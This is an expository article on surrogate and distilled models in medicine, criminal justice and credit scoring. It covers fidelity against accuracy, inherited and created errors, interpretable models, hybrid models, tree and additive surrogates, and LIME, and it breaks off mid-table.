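# Distilled and surrogate models in high-stakes use: methods, failures and human oversight

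## What distilled and surrogate models are

A surrogate model approximates a more complex model but is simpler or takes less computation to run. The original model may be a neural network with millions of adjustable weights, a physical simulation that takes hours to run, or an enormous table of precomputed answers. To build the surrogate, an engineer runs the original on many inputs, records the outputs, and fits the surrogate to those pairs. The engineer does not need to see the original's inner workings or know which outputs were correct.

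The names for these models vary by field. Distillation trains a small neural network, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Scientists who approximate a physical simulation call the approximation an emulator and the simulation its parent. In research on explainable AI, a surrogate is usually a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, used to approximate one they can't. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) uses "surrogate" only for fast emulators and treats readable models as something else. In its broad sense, "surrogate" covers student networks, emulators and readable approximations.

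For example, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict whether stroke patients would be dead or disabled six months later. The training records came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s, and the inputs are 25 facts recorded on entry to the trial, including age, level of consciousness and blood pressure. Some of the models are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and a doctor cannot tell by inspecting them why one patient scores 20% and another 60%. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, sent invented patients to each model, collected the predictions and wrote a surrogate that adds up simple terms, with points for age, extra points above some threshold, and further points when two findings occur together. On patients who joined the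 trial later, these sums accounted on average for 97.6% of the variation in the original models' outputs (an R-squared of 0.976). The neural networks were the hardest to match, at 94.1%.

The methods have separate origins. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (1989), Sacks, Welch and colleagues worked with scientific codes that needed too much computation to run often. They fitted a faster statistical predictor to a limited number of runs, and it also estimated its own uncertainty. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree to imitate its classifications. In 2006, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil showed that one small network could match an ensemble of thousands of models whose predictions were pooled, and they called the method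 model compression. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), credited Caruana's group with the idea, generalised the group's training method and called the result distillation.

### Replacement and explanation

People build surrogates either to replace the original model or to explain it. A replacement runs instead of the original. For example, a hospital might put a small network on a bedside monitor because the large one is too slow. When the surrogate is built for explanation, the original still makes the predictions, and a person reads the surrogate to understand them.

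Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, made this distinction after noticing a conflict in how researchers scored the rules they extracted from neural networks. They wanted both high fidelity (a close match to the network's outputs) and high accuracy (a close match to the truth). But when the network misclassifies a patient, the rules can either repeat the mistake, which lowers accuracy, or correct it, which lowers fidelity. No rule set can avoid both losses, so its builder has to know what the rules are for.

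Whether a surrogate should reproduce its original's errors depends on what the surrogate is for. Liu and Yang planted flaws in copies of their stroke models. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of patients, enough to turn a prediction of 50% into 27%. If a surrogate that has replaced the model reproduces this flaw, patients in the subgroup receive falsely reassuring predictions. But an auditor using the surrogate to find out what is wrong with the model needs it to reproduce the flaw, because a surrogate that omitted the flaw would hide the problem. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020), calls an explanatory surrogate that outperforms its original an "actively bad result", because it can obscure the original's limitations.

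Zhou and Bewley both advise builders to judge a replacement model only by accuracy and an explanatory model only by fidelity. The advice is sound for explanation but too strict for replacement. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that when a teacher is far more accurate than any small network trained alone, closer imitation is the most obvious way to narrow the gap. A builder may also want the student to keep other properties of the teacher, such as calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Emulators are an even clearer exception. If an aircraft wing exists only in a simulation, nobody has measured how it performs, so an engineer can often check only whether the emulator agrees with the simulation.

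### The common objective

Most methods for building a surrogate solve some version of one problem:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\,L(f(x),\, g(x))\,\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $f$ is the original model, $x$ is one input (for instance, the 25 facts about one stroke patient), and $f(x)$ is the original's output for it.
- $g$ is a candidate surrogate, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of models that the builder allows. Craven and Shavlik, for example, allowed decision trees with at most 15 branching points.
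- $q$ is the query distribution: the inputs on which the builder runs the original, and how often each kind of input occurs among them. The notation $x \sim q$ means that $x$ comes from this distribution.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the two outputs move apart. For numerical outputs it is often the squared difference; for yes-or-no outputs it can be 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement.
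- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of that loss over the query distribution.
- $\Omega(g)$ measures the complexity of the surrogate, such as its number of terms or the depth of its tree, and $\lambda$ (zero or more) sets how much fidelity the builder will give up for simplicity.
- $\min$ over $g \in \mathcal{G}$ means: choose the allowed surrogate for which the whole sum is smallest.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the design goal for readable surrogates in this form, as a faithfulness term plus $\lambda$ times a simplicity term. Other builders set $\lambda$ to zero and control complexity through $\mathcal{G}$ alone. In distillation, the size of the student network controls complexity. The stroke study illustrates the trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity. An analyst's surrogate with 42 terms reached an average R-squared of 0.959, while the language model's surrogates, with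 a median of 128 terms, averaged 0.976. The longer surrogates had about three times as many terms but scored less than 0.02 higher. Length may not account for all of that difference, because the analyst and the language model also built their surrogates in different ways.

The choice of $q$ matters as much as the choice of $\mathcal{G}$. A global surrogate has to follow the original over all the inputs it may receive, while a local surrogate has to follow it only near a single case. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) show that even a very simple model can track a complicated one within a small enough region, which makes local surrogates attractive. They also show that the explanation can depend on the size of the region. In a toy problem with two input features, they fitted simple surrogates to a neural network around one fixed point. As they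 widened the region, the weight on one feature moved from negative to positive. For the same point and the same network, a reader would conclude from the narrow surrogate that the feature pushed the prediction down, and from the wide one that it pushed the prediction up.

A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity relative to a stated evaluation distribution, which can differ from the distribution used for fitting.

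The formula doesn't include the correct labels, so a student can reach zero loss by matching the original model even if the original's errors harm patients. Hinton and colleagues found it helpful to add a second term, with a lower weight, that rewards the student for matching correct labels where they exist. Many people who distill models do the same. The student then has two targets, which sometimes conflict.

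### Fidelity against accuracy

For yes-or-no predictions, accuracy is the percentage of test cases that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the percentage on which the surrogate's and the original's predictions match.

Suppose that an original model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and that a surrogate agrees with it on 90 of the 100. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right about each of the ten patients on whom they disagree. The surrogate is therefore right about all 100 patients if those ten are the ones the original got wrong, but only 80 if the original was right about all ten. The surrogate's accuracy can't be inferred to be 90%, or 81% (90% of 90%), from the two figures alone.

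| Disagreements where the original was right | Disagreements where the original was wrong | Patients the surrogate gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80 |
| 9 | 1 | 82 |
| 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |

The row with 82 is the expected result if the disagreements fell at random, since the original is wrong on one patient in ten. In general, with the original's accuracy $A$ and the fidelity $F$ written as fractions, the surrogate's accuracy lies between $|A + F - 1|$ and $1 - |A - F|$. Narrowing this range further requires the true outcomes.

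Surrogates vary considerably in their accuracy and in how closely they match the original model. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN, which extracts decision trees from neural networks, on records of 303 heart-disease patients. The networks were 84.5% accurate and the extracted trees 81.8%, and the trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of cases, a measure called fidelity. A standard tree-growing algorithm trained directly on the patient records reached only 71.0% accuracy, so imitating the network produced a much better tree than learning from the data alone.

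Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the reverse on a data set of medical insurance costs. A neural network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R-squared of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in costs, while an equally simple linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. The surrogate's result was close to the worst possible, since the other figures imply a minimum of 65% for exact least-squares fits on a single set of data. The case shows that a faithful surrogate can predict outcomes less well than an equally simple model trained on them directly, but not how often this happens.

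Authors use "accuracy" and "fidelity" in different senses, so readers need to check what each author means. Poyiadzi and colleagues use "accuracy" interchangeably with fidelity. Simulation engineers often use "fidelity" for closeness to the real system. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) uses it this way when it states that a surrogate always has strictly less fidelity than the model it approximates. That claim would be too strong if "fidelity" meant giving correct answers on test cases, because Zhou lists several studies in which the extracted rules generalised better than the network they came from.

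### Inherited and created error

A surrogate's errors are either inherited or created. It copies inherited errors from the original, and makes created errors on cases that the original gets right.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the heart-disease figures are enough to separate the tree's inherited errors from its created ones. The tree and the network disagree on 5.9% of patients. Some of these disagreements are created errors, and the rest are repairs, where the tree is right and the network is wrong. The tree is 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the network, so created errors exceed repairs by 2.7 points. This means that created errors affect 4.3% of patients and repairs 1.6%. The network was wrong on 15.5% of patients, and subtracting the 1.6 points of repairs leaves 13.9 points of inherited error. About three quarters of the tree's mistakes were therefore inherited from the network.

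Created and inherited errors call for different checks. Running both models on the same patient exposes every created error as a disagreement, even if the patient's outcome is unknown. This comparison can't detect inherited errors because the two models agree on them. A hospital could find perfect agreement between a surrogate and its original on a million patients and learn nothing about the mistakes they share. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) expresses mathematically that once imitation is perfect, the remaining error is exactly the original model's own.

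Students may even pick up mistakes more readily than correct answers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 networks and compared students with control networks that had learned nothing from the teacher. Where the teacher had a clear influence, agreement with its wrong answers rose more than agreement with its right ones. This is probably partly a ceiling effect, because competent networks already agree on most of the cases they both get right, which leaves little room for that agreement to grow. The wrong answers still transfer, so the practical consequence is the same.

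When a surrogate is meant to explain a model, copying the model's errors is not a flaw in the surrogate, but those errors can still mislead a reader who takes a fact about the model for a fact about patients. Liu and Yang's language model found 601 unexpected relationships in the eight stroke models that had no planted flaw. Only 11% of these relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Most of the relationships that did not hold were noise in the original models.

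### Where created errors come from

A surrogate can depart from its original for three reasons, and each has its own remedy.

The class of surrogates may be too simple to match the original model. Eshbaugh trained a network on a curve that rises and falls several times, and the network fitted it almost perfectly. The best straight line through the network's outputs explained none of their variation. More queries to the network would not have helped, because no straight line can follow such a curve.

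The queries may miss part of the input space. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that reads handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors arose because one number in the student, its overall bias towards answering "3", was too low. After the researchers corrected that number, total errors fell to 109, with only 14 on threes, so the student had learned much about what a 3 looks like from the teacher's graded outputs for other digits. The researchers could make this correction because they knew which digit was missing and had test images of it to tune against. A builder who does not know that a group of patients is absent from the queries lacks both the knowledge and the test cases needed for such a correction.

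Finally, training may fail to produce a close copy even when the model class is rich enough and data is plentiful. Stanton and colleagues gave a student the same architecture as its teacher, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. Agreement approached 100% only when the researchers started the student with weights already part of the way towards the teacher's.

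## Deciding whether to approximate at all

Someone with a complex model has four options: run it as it is, train a simpler model on real outcomes instead, approximate it with a surrogate, or divide the cases between a simple model and the complex one.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original | No created errors, and nothing further to build or check | May be too slow, too large for the device, or impossible to explain |
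| Train a readable model on real outcomes | People can see the reasons it actually uses | Needs recorded outcomes, and may predict less well |
| Fit a surrogate | Saves computing time or memory, or describes an original whose owner keeps it secret | Adds created errors to the inherited ones |
| Combine a readable model with a complex one | Gives reasons for many cases while keeping the complex model for hard ones | The hard cases still come without readable reasons |

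### Models interpretable by design

A model is interpretable by design if people can read it directly, without a surrogate to explain it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and generalised additive models as examples. A scoring system adds up whole-number points, as many bedside risk scores do. A generalised additive model has one curve for each input and adds up the heights of the curves, so a doctor can see on a single graph how age changes the risk. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs.

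Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

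$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i) \neq y_i\,] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(g)$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the training data, $y_i$ is what happened to person $i$, the bracket counts 1 for each wrong prediction, and size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point. The formula has the same shape as the objective for surrogates, except that the target is the recorded outcome $y$ and not the output $f(x)$ of another model. The rule list therefore has no original to inherit errors from, although it can still learn mistakes in the records.

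Finding the best short model is a hard computational problem. CORELS solved it in under a minute for the Florida data behind these rules. But Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that methods that explicitly search for compact models take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

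Suppose a bank uses a complex credit model and wants a readable surrogate to explain it. If the surrogate matched the model for every applicant, the bank could discard the model and use the surrogate instead. If the bank still needs the model, the two must differ for some applicants, and the explanation is wrong for those people. Rudin concludes that when a surrogate agrees with a model 90% of the time, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

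Even a surrogate that matches a model's predictions may misrepresent how the model works, because two models can reach the same answer from different inputs. A surrogate might use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal record, since the three are correlated. In practice, when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as ages, diagnoses and debts, a readable model often predicts about as well as a complex one, so an institution loses little by using the readable model instead.

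The claim that an explanation must be wrong somewhere is close to true by definition, but the problem is less serious than it sounds. A bank that runs both the original model and the one that explains it can check whether they agree about a particular applicant, and withhold the explanation when they don't. The harder objection to answer is that two models can agree without relying on the same facts. The practical conclusion also depends on how accurate readable models are. If they were much less accurate, an imperfect explanation of a better model could be worth having. The argument doesn't apply to models that replace the original, since they aren't used to explain it.

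Rudin also gives practical reasons for preferring short models. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge may also not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, whereas anyone reading the three rules can see what they leave out. The rules and COMPAS had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

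Interpreting a model's results can help make it more accurate. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results improved performance more, because it exposed faults in the data that the team could then correct.

### The Rashomon set

Why would a readable model so often do as well? Rudin's answer rests on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same murder. It contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

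$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : \text{error}(g) \le \text{error}(g^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $g^*$ is the best of them, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the user will tolerate.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the set with loan data that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, had released for a contest to build a black box and then explain it. Seven methods, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, predicted default with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. The most accurate was a readable additive model, and a decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72%. The models relied on different inputs. For example, the share of available credit in use had a considerable effect in the logistic regression and none in the additive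 model.

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ, then every ball of radius $\delta$ centred on a complex model contains at least one simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of such balls that fit inside it without overlapping, and a larger set has room for more balls.

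The argument fails if simple models can't closely approximate complex ones, as in Eshbaugh's example of a straight line that can't match a curve that rises and falls. Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that simple decision trees can, because shallow trees approximate deeper ones well.

Chance in the outcomes tends to enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. Two borrowers with identical records may fare differently, and a complex model trained on them will partly fit chance patterns that don't recur. An analyst who sees poor results on new cases then restricts the models to simpler ones, and a larger share of those perform similarly. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for outcomes such as reoffending, illness and default, which nobody can predict closely.

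A builder can get a rough idea of how large the set of good models is before searching it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms. If they perform alike, the set is probably large, though this is only a correlation. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) also recommends a quick check first, because the search itself can take a lot of computation. For some simple model classes, software can now list the good models. One program produced the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data, from which an expert could choose, for instance, a tree whose predicted risk never falls as prior offences rise.

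### How much accuracy readable models give up

Studies usually report these comparisons as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, the C statistic is the same quantity. It measures only the order of the predictions, so a model that halved every patient's risk would keep its score despite being badly calibrated.

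In the stroke trial, more complex models did not perform better. Liu and Yang report C statistics of 0.789 to 0.794 for four kinds of model, with logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine scoring highest and the neural network lowest.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found that black boxes were more accurate than an additive model across eight yes-or-no tasks, with an average AUC of 0.917 against 0.900. At those averages, if each model ranked 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would get 83 pairs wrong and the additive model 100. They call this a "real accuracy cost", but accept that it doesn't settle questions such as whether people can contest a decision. The additive model had no terms for combinations of inputs, so a readable model with a few such terms might recover part of the difference.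 The tasks also included spam filtering, where outcomes depend less on chance than in medicine and a complex model can improve accuracy more.

Results can differ within one disease. *A SHAP-based explainable multi-level stacking ensemble learning method* (2025) compared a combination of many models with logistic regression for predicting how long stroke patients stay in hospital. For strokes caused by a blockage, the combination scored 0.824 against 0.805 for logistic regression. For strokes caused by bleeding, it scored 0.843 against 0.828, a difference that could be due to chance. That gain was nearly as large but came from much less data, so the bleeding result is only weak evidence that complexity doesn't help.

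Complex models have a clearer advantage on broad benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) uses Elo scores, as in chess, to rate methods on tabular data. Its best explainable boosting machine scored 1292 and a tuned group of neural networks scored 1569, which means the networks would win about five in six comparisons. The networks took about 10 seconds per 1,000 rows, and the boosting machine took 0.2. But speed alone is a poor reason to choose the explainable model, because a tuned version of CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, scored 1475 and took 0.08 seconds.

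More recently, *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) presented a network with 400 million parameters that makes predictions for a new table without training on it. It achieved a higher Elo rating than tuned conventional systems across the benchmark's 51 datasets, but Elo counts wins, not their size. Compared with one set of tuned neural networks, TabFM's typical error was 18% lower on classification tasks but only 4% lower when predicting quantities.

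These results are evidence against Rudin's (2025) claim in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complex networks cannot improve on simpler methods for many problems with noisy outcomes. They don't refute it, because the rankings don't separate noisy problems from predictable ones. A builder has to run the comparison on their own data, with more than one readable method. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among seven readable methods across 79 classification datasets, so a poor result from one method is weak evidence about the others.

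### Originals that are hard to replace

Some models are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret. Rudin notes that the recidivism score COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be readable if its owner published it. Sellers have a reason not to publish, since few customers would pay for a model they could see was just three rules. Some also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score should have become a better borrower. That argument holds when people raise their score by paying off debts, but not when they change an input that merely correlates with the outcome.

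Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. She concedes that too broad a ban could discourage useful products. A weaker proposal would require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Without such rules, an outsider who can only query a commercial model may have no better way to study it than by building a surrogate.

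People who want predictions rather than an audit may not need the secret model. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fitted linear surrogates to the stroke risks that GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for invented patients' risk factors.

On real patients, the surrogates ranked stroke risk about as well as the Framingham profile, an established readable score. The C-index, a version of the C statistic that allows for the timing of events, was 0.711 to 0.713 for the surrogates and 0.712 for the Framingham profile. A clinic that wanted stroke predictions could have used the Framingham profile instead, but the surrogates were useful for studying what the language models had learned.

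Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate work with images and text. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Some image networks are still partly readable because they compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that they are nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, but harder to train. The dispute doesn't apply to physical simulations whose outcomes nobody has measured, because a readable model would have only the simulation to learn from.

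### Hybrid models

A hybrid model sends each case either to a readable model or to a complex one. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), the readable model replaces an existing black box on some cases. The system's transparency is the share of cases the readable model handles, from 0 for a pure black box to 1 for a fully readable model.

In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) built hybrid models that combined a short list of rules with a black box. A case that meets one of the rules gets that rule's answer, and any other case goes to the black box. A builder can train the black box first and then find rules to take over some of its cases, or choose the rules first and then train the black box with extra weight on the cases they don't cover. On two of three datasets, which concerned income and employment, the rules could handle about 70% of cases without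 making the hybrid less accurate than the black box alone.

Experts can check the rules once, and Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee could review the black box's decisions on cases the rules don't cover. The committee would then have to review 30% of cases, which may be too many for a busy court or hospital. People in those cases also get no readable reason for the decision, so a high average transparency can hide a group that never gets one.

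### A decision procedure

These findings suggest an order of work for a builder:

1. Run the original if it is fast enough, fits the device and nobody needs its reasons.
2. If reasons matter and recorded outcomes exist, start with simple models, move on to additive ones and then to complex ones, and measure the gain at each step on cases kept out of training. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends this sequence.
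3. Set the tolerable loss of accuracy, $\varepsilon$, before seeing the results, according to what an error costs the people affected. Use a readable model if one falls within it.
4. If readable models fall short only on some kinds of case, try a hybrid, and decide who will review the cases that go to the black box.
5. Fit a surrogate if the original is too slow or too large, if its owner keeps it secret, or if no readable model performs well enough. Where a readable model exists, report its accuracy beside the surrogate's.

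## Fitting a readable surrogate to a prediction model

After deciding to explain a model with a surrogate, a builder must choose between a global and a local one. A hospital checking a risk model before buying it needs a global surrogate, because it has to know how the model treats every kind of patient. A doctor who wants to know why one patient scored 60% may need only a local one.

Fitting a global surrogate takes four steps:

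1. Choose the query distribution. The simplest choice is the original's training records with the outcomes removed, but a builder can also use new records or invent them.
2. Run the original on every query and record its output.
3. Fit a tree, a rule list or an additive model to those outputs. If the original gives probabilities, it is better to fit those than yes-or-no answers, since a "yes" could mean 51% or 99%.
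4. Measure fidelity on queries kept out of the fit.

### Trees that make their own queries

A tree-growing algorithm splits the records in two, then splits each part again, so each successive split is based on fewer records. Craven and Shavlik had 303 heart-disease patients and trained on about 273 of them at a time. After three even splits, each branch has only about 34 patients from which to choose the fourth, and a threshold chosen from so few may reflect chance. This shortage is unavoidable when learning from real outcomes, but someone building a surrogate can always use the original model to label more cases.

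TREPAN fits a decision tree to a neural network's predictions and generates extra training cases within each branch. If a branch contains patients over 60 with high cholesterol, for example, the algorithm invents patients who meet both conditions and labels them with the network. It considers at least 1,000 real and invented patients before choosing the next split. It works first on the branch with the most room for improvement, which it finds by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A split can also take the form "at least two of these three conditions", which keeps the tree short. On four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases.

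TREPAN draws each input separately, so a generated patient can combine values that never occur together. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by first modelling the training data as a mixture of clusters. Inputs still vary independently within a cluster, but a cluster of older patients can also have higher blood pressure. To generate a patient for a branch, the algorithm picks a cluster at random, weighted by how much of it lies within the branch's limits, and draws each input from a bell curve cut off at those limits. An older method, born-again trees, generates patients from the whole population and discards those outside the branch, which deep in a tree means nearly all of them.

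Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity on all 12 problems than trees grown by CART, a standard algorithm that makes no new queries. Five of the problems appear below. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

| Original model | Measure of fidelity | New queries in each branch | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, prostate cancer (97 cases) | F1, higher is better | 0.900 | 0.818 |
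| Random forest, breast cancer (569 cases) | F1, higher is better | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Random forest, skin disease (366 cases) | F1, higher is better | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Neural network, student grades (382 cases) | Squared error, lower is better | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Controller for a pendulum | Squared error, lower is better | 0.56 | 1.66 |

The largest gain in F1 came on the smallest medical dataset, as expected if having too few records makes CART's trees worse. With several hundred records, the gain could be negligible.

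More queries also make the tree more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model. With 20,000 queries for each split, two trees had the same condition at 67% of corresponding nodes, compared with 25% for born-again trees. About a third of the conditions still differed, so a reader shouldn't attach much meaning to any single threshold.

The diabetes tree exposed a dangerous pattern in the original model. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted low risk for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who may have advised them on how to lower their risk. A clinic that followed the model might withdraw preventive care from the patients who were benefiting from it. The team confirmed that the pattern was present in both the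 original model and the data. The original model had an F1 score of only 0.24 against real diagnoses, so the tree was useful for finding this fault but would have predicted diabetes poorly.

### Rule lists

A rule list is shorter than a tree but can be harder to follow, because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. Bastani's team tested this on 46 graduate students who knew machine learning. One question required them to work out which conditions mattered for a particular group of patients, and 91% answered it correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the rule list. Doctors and judges without that background might do worse with both.

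If the original model is a collection of decision trees, a builder can take the surrogate's rules from their branches. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) treats this as a problem of choosing, from all the branches, a set of rules that together cover the training cases without overlap and keep the prediction error low. The resulting rules use conditions from the original, which gives some assurance that the two models work in similar ways. The method needs access to the original's trees, so auditors can't use it on a secret model.

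### Additive surrogates

To fit an additive surrogate, the builder chooses the curves, one for each input, that minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{p} h_i(x^t_i)\Big)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of queries, $f(x^t)$ is the original's output for query $t$, $h_0$ is a constant and $h_i$ is the curve for input $i$. The curves can be smooth, or made of many small steps.

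Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used additive surrogates to audit risk-scoring models they could not query. They needed only a table of each person's score and later outcome. They fitted one additive model to the scores and another, of the same form, to the outcomes, and subtracted one model's curves from the other's. If the age curve for the scores is higher than the age curve for the outcomes at age 30, the score assigns 30-year-olds more risk than the outcomes justify. When a score did not rise steadily with the log-odds of the outcome, they rescaled it first so that the two models could be compared.

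The method passed two tests on scores whose workings were partly known. The first score predicted whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, adding 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The surrogate recovered those points and assigned none to the remaining inputs. The second was a Chicago police score. The auditors gave the surrogate eight inputs that the police said they had not used, including race and sex, and its curves for all eight were flat.

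The surrogate did much less well on COMPAS, the secret recidivism score. Its typical error was 2.0 points on a scale of 1 to 10. A random forest did no better, so the simplicity of the additive form was not the cause. Adding 3,000 people to the data barely helped. Tan and colleagues suspected that their data lacked inputs that COMPAS uses, and devised a test for this. If a missing input affects both the score and the outcome, the additive models of the score and the outcome should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores studied. An auditor should run this test before reading the curves, because a curve for race may partly reflect the effect of a missing input that correlates with race.

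The main weakness of additive models is that they can hide interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the original model contains the term $x_1 x_2$, and $x_1$ is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 1 to the output when $x_1$ is 1 and subtracts 1 when $x_1$ is −1. Averaged over all values of $x_1$, the effect is zero, so the curve for $x_2$ looks exactly as it would without the interaction. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, added this term and two other interactions to an artificial problem. The typical gap between the surrogate and the neural network rose from 0.08 to 0.35, but the curve for $x_2$ did not change.

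The same thing happens with real data. In a bicycle-hire dataset, demand on working days peaks in the two rush hours, and at weekends it peaks around midday. A single curve for time of day can't describe both patterns. The additive surrogate's error in predicting hires was 0.98, compared with 0.38 for the network it imitated. Adding terms for pairs of inputs reduced the surrogate's error to 0.60, but more terms make a surrogate harder to read. A model with 25 inputs has 300 possible pairs, so the builder has to choose a few, as the language model did when it wrote surrogates for the stroke models.

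### LIME

For a local surrogate, the best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or the patches of an image.
2. Make several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. For a table of numbers, change the values at random instead.
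3. Run the original on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case.
5. Pick the few parts that matter most, fit a weighted linear model to them, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the real case, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of parts present in $z$, and $D$ is the distance between $x$ and $z$. $\Omega$ rules out any surrogate with more than a chosen number of terms. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance, and therefore how large a region the surrogate describes.

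The choice of width can reverse an explanation, as in a toy problem from Poyiadzi and colleagues. For example, an invented model might predict the risk of death for a stroke patient with a blood pressure of 150. It gives higher risks to patients with very low pressure, as the table shows.

| Blood pressure | Predicted risk | Weight with $\sigma = 10$ | Weight with $\sigma = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
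| 120 | 40% | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
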